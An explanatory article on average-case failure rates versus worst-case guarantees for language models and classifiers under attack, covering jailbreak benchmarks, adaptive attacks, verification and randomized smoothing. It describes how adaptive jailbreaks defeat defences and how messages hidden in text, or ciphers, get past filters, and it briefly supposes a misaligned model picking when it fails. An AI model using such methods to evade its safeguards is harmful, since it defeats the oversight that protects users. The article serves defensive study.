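# Average-Case Failure Probabilities and Worst-Case Guarantees for AI Systems Under Attack

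## What a failure probability means when someone chooses the inputs

The failure probability of an AI system is the chance that it does something its developers want it never to do. A chatbot might give working instructions for a weapon, or an automated assistant might delete a customer's files. Most of the debate concerns large language models, programs that take in a text (the prompt) and produce another text in reply. Developers and outside testers run such a model on hundreds or thousands of prompts and divide the number of bad replies by the number of prompts. The result depends as much on where the prompts came from as on the model, because a person who wants weapon instructions sends different prompts from ordinary users and will keep changing them until one works.

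### Who picks the input

Write $M$ for a model and $x$ for an input, and suppose for the moment that $M$ always gives the same reply to the same input, so that each input either causes a failure or doesn't. Let $D$ be a probability distribution over inputs, for instance the prompts that the public sends on an ordinary day. The average-case failure rate is

$$p = \Pr_{x \sim D}[M \text{ fails on } x].$$

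Here $x$ is drawn at random from $D$, so a tester can estimate $p$ by drawing $n$ inputs and counting failures, provided $p$ is not much below $1/n$. If $p is much smaller than that, the count is nearly always zero. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, gives the example of a tester who can run at most a billion trials and faces a failure rarer than one in a billion. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, want to estimate such small probabilities because a change in the inputs can make a very rare failure much more likely.

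The worst case replaces the distribution with a set $S$, which might hold every prompt below a certain length or every misspelling of one sentence. $M$ fails in the worst case if it fails on any input in $S$, as if someone with complete knowledge and unlimited time had picked $x$. A worst-case guarantee is a proof or bound that holds for every input in $S$. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) defines worst-case robustness as one minus the highest risk that any attack in a stated family can produce. A failing input can exist even when $p$ is tiny, because the average of a billion 0s and one 1 is close to 0 while their maximum is 1. A successful attack proves that such an input exists, but a failed attack doesn't prove that there is none, since the attacker may have lacked time or information, as *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*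 (2025) points out. Proving that no failing input exists is very hard for a large model.

Real attackers have neither complete knowledge nor endless time. Let $A$ be an attacker with stated aims, knowledge and access, and let $b$ be a budget, in queries, hours or dollars. The attacker tries one input after another and may study each reply before choosing the next. The quantity of interest is then

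$$q_A(b) = \Pr[\text{some input that } A \text{ tries within budget } b \text{ makes } M \text{ fail}].$$

The average case and the worst case both turn up as extremes of this. If $A$ draws $b$ prompts blindly from $D$, then $q_A(b) = 1-(1-p)^b$, which for a single try is just $p$. If $A$ can afford to go through the whole of $S$, then $q_A(b)$ is one when $S$ contains a failing input and zero when it doesn't. The model is the same throughout, and only the way of picking $x$ has changed. (The picker need not be an outsider, either: a misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developers did not intend, might in effect select the occasion for its own failure.)

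### One prompt in a billion

Suppose a model fails on one ordinary prompt in a billion and its operator handles a billion prompts a day. That volume is realistic, since ChatGPT users were sending over 2.5 billion messages a day by mid-2025, according to the United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. The model then fails once a day on average, and the chance of at least one failure on any given day is $1-(1-10^{-9})^{10^9}$, or about 63%.

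If a user finds the failing prompt, by luck or by effort, and sends it another thousand times that day, it will fail every time, and the operator will log about 1,001 failures. $p$ is still one in a billion, because the model and the distribution of ordinary prompts have not changed, and the thousand repeats were not drawn from that distribution.

If $D$ covers all traffic, including this user's, the failure rate that day was about one in a million. That describes the day correctly, but the tester had to estimate the rate beforehand, and the traffic now depends on what somebody has since learned about the model. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) forecast how a model will behave over many more queries than anyone has tested. They explicitly assume that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution and that adversaries do not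 adapt. The method does well under those assumptions. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. A user who finds one prompt that makes the model fail and keeps sending it breaks both assumptions.

$p$ also doesn't measure how hard it is to find a prompt that makes the model fail. Suppose a model fails exactly when a cryptographic hash of the prompt, a scrambled fingerprint that is quick to compute and hard to reverse, begins with thirty zero bits. About one prompt in a billion qualifies. An attacker who doesn't know the rule has to send about a billion prompts, but one who knows it can compute hashes on a home computer, find a qualifying prompt in minutes and send only that one. (If the rule required many more zeros, even the informed attacker could not find a failing prompt in practice, and neither could an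 honest tester; Hilton uses hash functions to make this point.) Now suppose a model fails on every prompt in an obscure format that one user in a billion uses. Its $p$ is also about one in a billion, but anyone who thinks of the format can make the model fail on the first attempt.

### Where the chance comes from

Most chatbots compute a probability for each possible next fragment of text and draw one at random according to those probabilities, so the same prompt can get a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. Jones and colleagues call the probability that a fixed query produces a given behaviour its elicitation probability. If $p(x)$ is the elicitation probability of failure for the input $x$, the average-case failure rate is the mean of $p(x)$ over inputs drawn from $D$.

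Two models with the same average failure probability can differ greatly in how easily an attacker can make them fail. Suppose one model always fails on one prompt in a billion and never on any other, while a second has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on each prompt. Their operators would see about the same number of failures in ordinary traffic. An attacker who chooses a bad prompt for the first model is certain to make it fail, but choosing the input doesn't help against the second, where the attacker can only keep trying.

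Repeating a refused request can be quite effective. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested five small open models on 313 plainly worded harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it always chose the most likely next token. When they sampled 10,000 replies to each request, 74.0% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. Larger commercial systems with extra filters may well do better, but a single refusal is weak evidence about any model that samples its replies.

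Hilton remarks that one can treat the random draws as extra bits attached to the input, which makes the model deterministic again. This is harmless for estimating $p$, but for security it hides the fact that a user picks the prompt but not the bits. The user can still get fresh bits by asking for another reply, as often as the operator allows.

A further kind of uncertainty has nothing to do with the model. Will a capable person with a grudge turn up this year, and with how much money? If $\pi(A)$ is the expected number of attackers of kind $A$, each with budget $b_A$, the expected number who succeed is

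$$\sum_A \pi(A)\, q_A(b_A).$$

Testers can narrow down $q_A$ by attacking the model themselves, but they can't estimate $\pi(A)$ this way and need evidence such as crime records and the histories of banned accounts. A one per cent risk could therefore mean that one ordinary prompt in a hundred fails, that a particular prompt fails one time in a hundred, or that there is a one in a hundred chance of a competent attacker appearing at all. Retraining the model might fix the particular prompt without changing the chance that an attacker appears.

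### Safeguards and the people who get round them

Safeguards are measures that stop a model's harmful outputs. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, run separate classifiers that screen prompts and replies, and ban users who misbehave. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sorts safeguards by function. System safeguards stop people with access from getting harmful behaviour out of the model, access safeguards keep those people out, and maintenance safeguards keep the others effective over time. The Institute also advises developers to state which threat actors they are considering, and to reassess regularly because new jailbreaks develop.

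A jailbreak is a technique in which the user, acting as the attacker, writes an input that gets a model to produce what its safeguards are meant to block. In the related technique of prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in a web page or email that the model reads for the user. Red teaming is the search for such failures by people or programs acting as attackers, usually so that the developer can fix them. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) extends the term to any systematic search for a system's vulnerabilities, limitations or potential for misuse.

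The simplest way to measure resistance to jailbreaks is to test systems on a fixed list of them. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) put 264 hazardous requests to eight open-weight systems (models whose parameters anyone can download), first unaltered and then rewritten with known jailbreak techniques. Unsafe replies rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. The lower figure is not the failure rate in ordinary use, because every unaltered request already asked for something hazardous. The higher figure is an average over a different fixed list, not a worst case. Three of the systems gave fewer unsafe replies under attack than without it, possibly because they had learned to refuse anything that looked like a jailbreak, whatever it asked for.

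An adaptive attacker changes each attempt in light of the defence and earlier results, rather than working from a fixed list, and this can raise the success rate enormously. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted attacks to each of 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Against most of the defences, the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time. Two of the defences work by marking or repeating the trusted parts of the prompt. Stock attacks got past these as little as 1% of the time, while an adaptive search got past both more than 95% of the time. Nasr and colleagues deliberately allowed a large amount of computing power, which corresponds to a very high $b$ in $q_A(b)$, because they wanted to know whether the defences could be broken, not how much computing power that would take.

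Other testers do fix a budget. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) allows its adaptive attacker up to ten rounds of queries against the defended system. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), from the safety organisation FAR.AI, estimates the dollar cost of finding a universal jailbreak, a reusable one that works on most harmful requests in a domain. The team assembled 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly adapted from public sources, and tested combinations of them in July 2026 on requests about weapons and hacking. Finding a universal jailbreak by random search cost about $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and about $278 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

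The same experiment comes close to isolating the effect of who picks the input, because the random and expert-chosen combinations drew on the same techniques and targeted the same models. Against Grok 4.5, 63 of 1,000 random combinations were universal jailbreaks, compared with 385 of the 500 that experts put together. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the counts were 18 and 231.

Neither method found anything against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. But Timm and colleagues had left out every attack that adapts to the target's replies, and they say that a clean result does not guarantee security. Within weeks, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) reported in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that someone had found a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. The two results are consistent because they concern different attackers.

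### Two traditions of testing

Machine learning took its methods of measuring performance from statistics. In the textbook set-up, examples come independently from one unknown distribution. The researcher trains a model on some of them and tests it on the rest, and the error rate on the held-out examples estimates the error rate on future examples from the same source. This is sensible for a machine that reads postcodes on envelopes, because people do not alter their handwriting to defeat it. It has always suited spam filters less well, because spammers reword their messages to get past them.

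Cryptographers and security engineers assume that the attacker knows how the system works, a principle Auguste Kerckhoffs set out in 1883. Nasr and colleagues describe formal definitions of security as covering all possible attackers within some limit on computation. This is a little weaker than a guarantee for the worst case, because an attacker could always guess a secret key by luck. Cryptographers therefore typically require that no attacker within the limit succeed with more than a negligible probability, which bounds $q_A(b)$ for every such attacker $A$ at once.

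The two traditions met over adversarial examples, a subject that took off in 2013 and 2014, when researchers showed that small changes to an image could make an otherwise accurate classifier mislabel it. Researchers then proposed many defences, and others regularly broke them with variants of simple, known attacks. Nasr and colleagues think this lesson mostly did not carry over to language models, and judge the adaptive testing of language-model defences to be worse than what the adversarial-examples field was doing a decade earlier. Part of the reason is that automated attacks on images are reliable and take little compute, while those on text are slow, take a lot of compute and are often less effective than a skilled person working by trial and error. Hiring many skilled people is expensive, whereas running a fixed list of old jailbreaks costs almost nothing.

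## Why guarantees over all inputs are out of reach for large models

Proving a worst-case guarantee requires a mathematical definition of both the permitted inputs and the property that the output must have. This is feasible for some systems. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) studied a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that consists of 45 small neural networks. Each network takes in five numbers, including the distance to the other aircraft and the speeds of both, and computes a score for each of five instructions. The system chooses the instruction with the lowest score. One property requires "strong right" to have the lowest score whenever another aircraft is near and approaching from the left. A range for each of the five numbers defines the permitted inputs, and a few inequalities between scores define the property.

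Engineers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. But the inputs vary continuously, so infinitely many untested encounters lie between any two tested ones, and only a proof can cover them all.

### Checking every case

In a network of this kind, each unit takes a weighted sum of the values in the previous layer and applies the rectified linear unit (ReLU) function, $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. If the sign of every unit's sum were known, the whole network would reduce to linear equations, and a standard algorithm could decide whether any permitted input breaks the property. But a unit's sum is usually positive for some permitted inputs and negative for others, so the verifier has to consider both cases. With $n$ units, there are up to $2^n$ combinations. The aircraft networks have 300 units each,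 which gives up to about $10^{90}$.

Most of those cases never need checking. Reluplex, Katz and colleagues' program, allows a unit's input and output to be inconsistent temporarily, repairs the inconsistency, and splits the problem in two only after repairing the same unit five times. Splitting on about 10% of the units was often enough, because the bounds on the remaining units then settled everything else. The program proved the "strong right" property in under five and a half hours. Another property, about distant and slower aircraft, took about 110 hours in total for 41 of the networks, and the program ran out of time on the other four. For a third property, it found an input on which the network gave the wrong instruction.

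Could a better program always be fast? Katz and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete. A method that was fast on every network would therefore also be fast on a huge family of other problems, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists. The proof turns a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies all of them. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a network can compute "not $x$" as $1-x$, and a clause with terms $q_1, q_2, q_3$ as

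$$y = 1 - \max(0,\; 1 - q_1 - q_2 - q_3),$$

which is 1 if at least one term is true and 0 if none is. The network then adds up its clauses. If there are $m$ of them, the output can reach $m$ only if the puzzle has a solution, so anyone who could always tell quickly whether the output can reach $m$ could solve every such puzzle quickly. (A few extra units deal with inputs between 0 and 1.)

This result applies to the hardest networks, and a particular network may be much easier to verify, as most of the aircraft networks were. At the other extreme, a classifier that takes only one weighted sum of its inputs needs no search, because a simple formula gives the distance from any input to the nearest input with a different label.

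### Looser proofs for larger networks

A verifier can save a lot of computation by overestimating the range of outputs a network can produce. Suppose a network takes a number $x$ between $-1$ and $1$ and computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. The true output is $|x|$, which never exceeds 1. A verifier that bounds each unit separately gets a maximum of 1 for each, and so an upper bound of 2 for the output. This bound is correct but too high, because the two units can't both reach 1 for the same $x$. The verifier can therefore prove that the output stays below 3, but not that it stays below 1.5, although that is also true. Such methods are sound, meaning they never certify a false claim, but their bounds are loose and tend to get looser with each layer.

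Another approach bounds how much each layer can magnify a change in its input and multiplies the bounds together. Bastounis, Higham and Tyukin give the formula in *A Survey of Inevitability Results in AI Instability*. If each of 30 layers can at most double a change, the bound for the whole network is a factor of about a billion, even if no actual change is doubled by every layer. Developers can train networks with smaller weights to lower this bound, but Bastounis and colleagues point out that in some settings this must reduce accuracy.

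*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) reported that no exact method had worked on networks of more than about 100,000 units, and that the looser methods couldn't yet handle a network good enough for ImageNet, a standard test with photographs in a thousand classes. Verifiers have improved since, largely by combining loose bounds with case splits where the bounds are not good enough. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) adapts Reluplex, an older tool, to convolutional networks, the classic design for image recognition, and still cites the aircraft networks as the sign that the technique could work on real-world systems.

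Language models are much larger. Llama-3-8B, which is small by today's standards, has roughly 460,000 units in its feed-forward layers for every token (a word or piece of a word) it reads. Unlike ReLUs, some of its operations are not piecewise linear, so Reluplex doesn't apply to it directly.

### Guarantees from random noise

Randomized smoothing avoids the size problem by treating the network as a black box. Given a classifier $f$ and an image $x$, it adds random Gaussian noise to every pixel, runs $f$ on the noisy copy, repeats this many times, and returns the most common answer. This procedure is a new classifier, $g$, and the guarantee applies to $g$, not to $f$.

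Suppose $f$ gives the answer A on a fraction $p_A$ of the noisy copies, and the runner-up on a fraction $p_B$. Cohen and colleagues proved that $g$ then answers A for every image within a distance

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

of $x$. Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard bell curve, and the distance is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, with brightness running from 0 to 1. If $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, then $\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ is about 1.28, $\Phi^{-1}(p_B)$ is about $-1.28$, and $R$ is about 0.64. An attacker could change one pixel by 163 of its 255 brightness levels, or a thousand pixels by 5 levels each, and $g$ would still answer A.

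The reason is that an attacker who shifts the image also shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies around it. If the shift is small compared with $\sigma$, the old and new clouds overlap a lot, so $f$ must still answer A on many of the new copies. In the worst case, all the wrong answers lie on the side towards which the attacker moves the image. Even then, after a shift of length $d$, $f$ answers A on a fraction $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - d/\sigma)$ of the copies. In the example this is 61% for a shift of 0.5, and it drops to 50% at 0.64, where the guarantee runs out. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from $p_A$ and $p_B$ alone. (The noisy copies by themselves would show only that $f$ is right on most perturbations, a weaker property known as probabilistic robustness.)

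Nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each image. This took 110 seconds per image and left a 0.1% chance of certifying too large a radius. On ImageNet, $g$ was both correct and certified at distance 0.5 for 49% of the test images, and at distance 3 for 12%. The noise also reduced accuracy when there was no attacker. The version that did best at distance 3 classified only 44% of unattacked images correctly, against 67% for the version that did best at 0.5.

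Those percentages mix worst case and average case. For each certified image, the guarantee covers every change within the stated distance, but the 49% is an average over 500 test images. An attacker who can also choose the image will pick one from the other 51%.

For some tasks short distances may be unavoidable. Bastounis and colleagues consider points spread evenly over the surface of a sphere of radius 1 in $n$ dimensions, where each point's hemisphere determines its correct label. In high dimensions nearly all the points lie very close to the equator. When $n$ is a million, at most one point in a thousand is more than about 0.03 away from it. A tiny push across the equator therefore changes the correct label of almost every point, and any accurate classifier has to be equally sensitive. Real photographs, however, are not spread evenly over a sphere, and a tiny change to a photograph of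 a peacock does not change its correct label. The argument therefore shows how this fragility can arise without proving that image classifiers must have it.

### Bounds from both sides for language models

A team from Tsinghua University and Peking University applied these ideas to text in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*. They bounded worst-case robustness from above with attacks and from below with smoothing. If an attack gets past a defence on 98 of 100 requests, the defence can be robust on at most 2 of them, so the attack sets an upper bound. A stronger attack can only lower this bound.

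The team took 50 harmful requests from a public benchmark and let an automated attacker append 20 tokens to each. Even a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the size that Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B use, allows about $10^{90}$ such endings, too many to try, so the attacker searched step by step, with full access to the model and its defence. The table gives the share of replies that the team counted as refusals.

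| Defence | What it does | Vicuna-7B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PPL | Blocks prompts that look like improbable text | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ICD | Adds examples of refusals to the prompt | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Self-reminder | Adds a reminder to behave safely | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PAT | Adds defensive text found by optimisation | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| Uniform | Swaps random tokens for others | 82% | 86% | 82% |
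| Absorb | Masks random tokens | 86% | 88% | 80% |
| SmoothLLM | Changes random characters | 62% | 68% | 64% |

A reply counted as a refusal if it contained one of ten stock phrases. The zeros therefore mean that the models stopped refusing, but not necessarily that they gave useful help with something harmful.

How good such a bound is depends heavily on the attack. When the team developed the same kind of attack on an undefended Llama-3-8B and only afterwards tried it on the defended versions, PPL, ICD, self-reminder and PAT kept refusals at 98% or more. Refusals fell to zero only when the attacker searched against the defended system itself. Against PPL on Llama-3-8B, a full search succeeded 99.3% of the time and a shorter one 88.0%. The shorter search succeeded just 8.0% of the time when the team aimed it at the model and ignored the PPL filter. A tester who ran only that last search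 would have reported 92% robustness, although the defence's true worst-case robustness on those requests is below 1%.

The last three defences in the table randomly change the prompt, and the team does not believe their high scores. Random changes make it hard for a search program to compare endings, so the attack may fail even when working endings exist.

For the lower bound the team smoothed a safety detector, a language model with instructions to label requests as safe or unsafe. In the Absorb version, a program masks each token with probability $\beta$, another model fills in the gaps, and the detector labels the result. If the attacker has changed $d$ tokens, then with probability $\beta^d$ the program masks all of them, and the detector gets exactly what it would have got without the attack. So if the detector labels a fraction $p_A$ of the masked copies of the original request unsafe,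 it must label at least

$$p_A - (1 - \beta^d)$$

of the masked copies of the altered request unsafe.

The bound shrinks very fast as more tokens are changed. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $p_A = 0.999$, it is 0.9% for two changed tokens and zero for three. To get any guarantee from bounds this small, the team had to treat a request as unsafe if as few as about one in 22,000 of its masked copies came out unsafe. They chose this threshold because no masked copy of their harmless calibration prompts had come out unsafe, which is encouraging but doesn't give a false-alarm rate for ordinary traffic. When they raised the threshold to 10%, the average certified radius was zero.

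The certified radii averaged about one to two tokens, ranging from 1.00 with a Vicuna-7B detector to 2.00 with GPT-4o for Absorb, and from 1.02 to 2.02 for Uniform. SmoothLLM certified between 2.25 and 3.84 characters. In a more favourable setting, where the attacker can substitute tokens only after a fixed opening, the Llama-3-8B detector reached 6.57 tokens with Absorb and 6.41 with Uniform. Each certificate needed a million random copies of the request, and the full set took about two weeks on eight high-end graphics processors.

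The gap between the two bounds is clearly large, although the team warns against comparing them directly because the table counts refusals by chatbots while the certificates give distances for detectors. By the formula above and the team's threshold, even a detector that labelled all million Absorb copies unsafe would get a certificate for only seven substitutions in the favourable setting. The guaranteed robustness against an attacker with 20 tokens is therefore zero, while the best attack leaves an upper bound of 80% or more. The true figure could be almost anywhere in between.

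### Distance and meaning

Better mathematics would close only part of this gap, because the certificates measure distance in token substitutions and most jailbreaks are not small substitutions. Wrapping a request in a long story, translating it or spreading it over several messages produces a prompt very far from the original by this measure. The certificates do not cover long handwritten jailbreaks or attacks that insert or delete tokens.

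A very small edit can make a harmful request harmless, such as changing "hack into" to "log into". The team estimated how many tokens one would have to remove from each of their 50 requests before it stopped being harmful, and the average was just over three. Even a detector that was always right could therefore keep the label "unsafe" for only about two arbitrary changes. The certified radii are already close to that, so certificates of this kind can't improve much for short requests. When the team repeated each request five times to make it longer, the estimated limit rose to 14.6 tokens, but the best certificate reached only 6.84.

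The other obstacle is that "harmful" has no formal definition. The aircraft property was an inequality between scores that anyone could check. For a chatbot, the team had to use a detector's label as a stand-in, so their certificate proves only that the detector will keep labeling the prompt "unsafe", and that label may be wrong. In one version, GPT-4o filled in the masked words, and the average certified radius rose to 2.76, above the team's estimated limit of 2.12 for a perfect detector. The likely reason is that GPT-4o filled in a harmful request from the context even when the harmful words were gone, so the larger radius may cover prompts for which "unsafe" is no longer the correct label.

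The property that a model's reply never begins with "sure", which many automated attacks aim for, is easy to state, but guaranteeing it gives no protection against an attacker who aims for some other opening. Precise properties of a chatbot's words tend to miss much of what people care about. For example, whether a paragraph of chemistry is harmful can depend on who is reading it and what they already know, and neither is part of the model's input.

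### Filters and cryptography

A developer might try to guarantee that a filter in front of the model catches every harmful prompt, instead of proving anything about the model itself. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) uses cryptography to argue that no such guarantee can hold for all models if the filter is much faster than the model it protects.

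The argument starts from the fact that ordinary text can carry a hidden message. Where two words would do equally well, one can stand for 0 and the other for 1. An attacker encrypts a harmful request, which turns it into bits that look random, and uses those bits to choose between such words in an otherwise innocent prompt. Since innocent writers' choices look random too, the filter detects nothing unusual.

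The model still has to be able to decrypt the message when the filter can't, and for this Ball and colleagues use a time-lock puzzle, a problem that is quick to set but slow to solve. The attacker picks two large primes, multiplies them to get $n$, and picks a random number $r$. The key to the message comes from

$$r^{2^t} \bmod n.$$

Anyone who doesn't know the primes has to start with $r$ and square it $t$ times, one after another, so extra computers don't help. The attacker knows the primes and can take a shortcut. If $t$ is large enough, the model has time to finish the squaring but the filter doesn't. The model then decrypts the request and carries it out.

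The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles are slow to solve, which most cryptographers accept but nobody has proved. It also assumes that innocent prompts vary enough for a message to be hidden in them, and that the filter is significantly faster than the model and has no access to its internals while in use. Ball and colleagues defend the assumption about speed by arguing that anyone with a trustworthy filter as powerful as the model would not need the model. But a developer might train a filter only to judge requests, and such a filter couldn't replace the model. In further theorems, the model either shares a secret key with the attacker or has a public key, which amounts to a backdoor, and even a filter with much more computing power than the model fails. Ball and colleagues also prove a result about filters on the model's replies, but for that result they construct both the model and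 the definition of harm.

The strongest assumption is about the model. The theorem states that there is a model for which every fast filter fails, and Ball and colleagues build one that looks for hidden messages, solves the puzzles and obeys what it finds. They concede that this behaviour may be contrived. An ordinary chatbot given the same prompt would presumably answer only the innocent text. The general result therefore does not settle whether a filter can work for a particular chatbot. Similarly, Katz and colleagues verified most of their aircraft networks even though the general verification problem is NP-complete.

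Ball and colleagues reply that contrived weaknesses can become real. They cite a flaw in programs on the Ethereum blockchain that seemed purely theoretical until thieves used it in 2016 to steal more than 60 million dollars. One example doesn't show how often this happens, but a milder version of their construction needs no contrived model. If a capable model can read a cipher or a rare language that its smaller filter cannot, a user can get a request past the filter by writing it that way. The developer can fix each such case by training the filter on it or by using a larger filter, and the theorem leaves open whether a monitor that reads the model's internal activations would do better. But to guarantee that a filter catches everything, the developer would have to prove that no such case remains, which would again require a formal definition of a harmful prompt.

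## Requiring correct behaviour on most perturbations instead of all

A guarantee becomes much easier to meet if it may fail on a small, stated fraction of the inputs in a set. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, worked this idea out for image classifiers. Take an image $x$ with the correct label $y$, and a set of permitted perturbations, for example all the ways of changing each pixel by at most 8 of its 255 brightness levels. Let $r$ be a probability distribution over that set, such as the uniform one. A classifier $h$ handles the image at tolerance $\rho$ if

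$$\Pr_{\delta \sim r}[h(x+\delta) \neq y] \le \rho.$$

With $\rho = 0.01$, the classifier may misclassify up to one in a hundred perturbed copies of an image. Its probabilistic accuracy is the share of test images for which it stays within this limit.

At $\rho = 0$ this is almost the worst-case requirement, but it still permits failures that have zero probability under $r$, such as a single bad point in a continuous range. At $\rho = 0.5$ the classifier needs to be right on only half of the copies. Robey and colleagues calculated the best straight-line classifier at each tolerance for a simple problem with two bell-shaped clouds of points. This classifier matches the worst-case optimum at $\rho = 0$ and the average-case optimum at $\rho = 0.5$.

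The failing fraction is an older measure, which Webb, Rainforth, Teh and Kumar proposed in 2018 without a pass mark. They defined a margin, the highest score that the network gives to any wrong label minus its score for the right one, and asked how often a random perturbation makes this margin zero or more. When failures are too rare for plain sampling, their method uses adaptive multilevel splitting, as Zhao (2025) explains in a survey of such estimators in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*. A program using this technique might start with a thousand random perturbations, keep the hundred that come closest to failure, replace the rest with slightly altered copies of those, and repeat. If it takes six rounds to reach failures, the failing fraction is about one in a million, and the estimate has taken far fewer than a million runs of the network.

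Robey and colleagues cite smoothed analysis as a precedent for ignoring rare bad cases. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng developed it to explain why the simplex method, a standard algorithm for optimising under linear constraints, is fast in practice even though some contrived problems make it extremely slow. In their analysis, an adversary picks a problem, and random noise then changes its numbers slightly. The expected running time is modest because slow problems are so rare that even a little noise nearly always turns them into fast ones. The precedent is weaker for security than it seems, because nothing changes an attacker's image after the attacker has chosen it unless the defender adds noise, as in randomized smoothing.

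### Training on the worst few per cent

A developer can't train a network directly on the share of perturbations it gets wrong. Training makes many tiny changes to the network's weights, each meant to reduce some measure of error, and a tiny change usually leaves the number of wrong answers unchanged. Robey and colleagues therefore use a loss $\ell$ that rises smoothly as the network gives the right label a lower probability. They minimise the conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance, which here is the mean loss over the worst fraction $\rho$ of perturbations.

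Suppose there are 100 equally likely perturbations, 95 with a loss of 0.1, four with a loss of 2 and one with a loss of 6. For $\rho = 0.05$, the CVaR is the mean of the worst five losses, which is 2.8. For $\rho = 1$ it is the mean of all 100, 0.235, and for $\rho = 0.01$ it is the maximum, 6. A network can therefore reduce its CVaR only by improving on the perturbations with the highest loss, but no single perturbation dominates the average unless $\rho$ is tiny.

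What makes this practical is that a program can compute CVaR without sorting the perturbations, from the formula

$$\mathrm{CVaR} = \min_{\alpha}\left\{\alpha + \frac{1}{\rho}\,\mathbb{E}_{\delta \sim r}\big[\max(0,\, \ell(\delta) - \alpha)\big]\right\}.$$

In the example, $\alpha = 0.1$ is a minimiser, and the formula gives $0.1 + 2.7 = 2.8$. For each training image, Robey and colleagues' algorithm draws 20 random perturbations, adjusts $\alpha$ until roughly a fraction $\rho$ of the losses exceed it, and changes the weights to reduce the excess. Finding $\alpha$ is easy for any network because the expression in braces is convex in $\alpha$. Adversarial training, the usual way to prepare a network for the worst case, has to search for the most damaging perturbation of every image and may not find it.

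Twenty samples are too few to show what the worst 1% of perturbations look like. Robey and colleagues tried training values of $\rho$ from 0.01 to 4 and were surprised to find that larger values tended to give better probabilistic accuracy, perhaps because training is unstable when $\rho$ is small. In practice, then, the training $\rho$ is a setting to tune. It can exceed 1, so it does not always represent a fraction of perturbations, and it need not match the $\rho$ that the finished classifier has to meet.

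### What the training buys

Robey and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes), SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and MNIST (handwritten digits). They measured adversarial accuracy with projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that repeatedly adjusts all the pixels in the direction that most increases the loss. The adversarial training in this table uses the same kind of attack to generate its training images.

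| Dataset | Training | Clean accuracy | Adversarial accuracy | Probabilistic accuracy, $\rho = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 94.38% | 1.25% | 79.17% |
| | Adversarial (PGD) | 84.38% | 47.07% | 82.32% |
| | CVaR | 93.82% | 0.71% | 88.55% |
| SVHN | Ordinary | 94.44% | 2.72% | 89.42% |
| | Adversarial (PGD) | 91.19% | 44.89% | 83.82% |
| | CVaR | 95.00% | 3.11% | 91.74% |
| MNIST | Ordinary | 99.37% | 0.01% | 96.66% |
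| | Adversarial (PGD) | 99.16% | 94.45% | 98.34% |
| | CVaR | 99.32% | 26.03% | 98.54% |

On CIFAR-10, CVaR training beat the best of nine other methods by 5.65 points on probabilistic accuracy, with almost no loss of clean accuracy. Under attack, the same network classified fewer than 1% of images correctly, which is no better than ordinary training. Training with smaller values of $\rho$ raised adversarial accuracy but lowered clean accuracy. The reported probabilistic accuracy is also slightly too high, because it is estimated from 100 random perturbations per image. An image passes if at most one of the 100 causes an error, so an image on which 3% of all perturbations cause errors would still pass about 19% of the time.

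Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, compared 13 training methods across 229 models and got a different ranking. On CIFAR-10, their adversarially trained network had a probabilistic accuracy of 98.01% at $\rho = 0.01$, against 92.56% for CVaR. Much of the disagreement arises because they count only the images that a network classifies correctly before any perturbation. They regard Robey and colleagues' inclusion of the others as an inconsistency, but their own rule leaves out the errors that adversarial training adds on clean images. Multiplying each figure by the network's clean accuracy gives the share of all images that it handles, which is about 82% for adversarial training, 83% for CVaR and 85% for ordinary training. The highest share, 89%, comes from a much simpler method, adding random noise to the training images.

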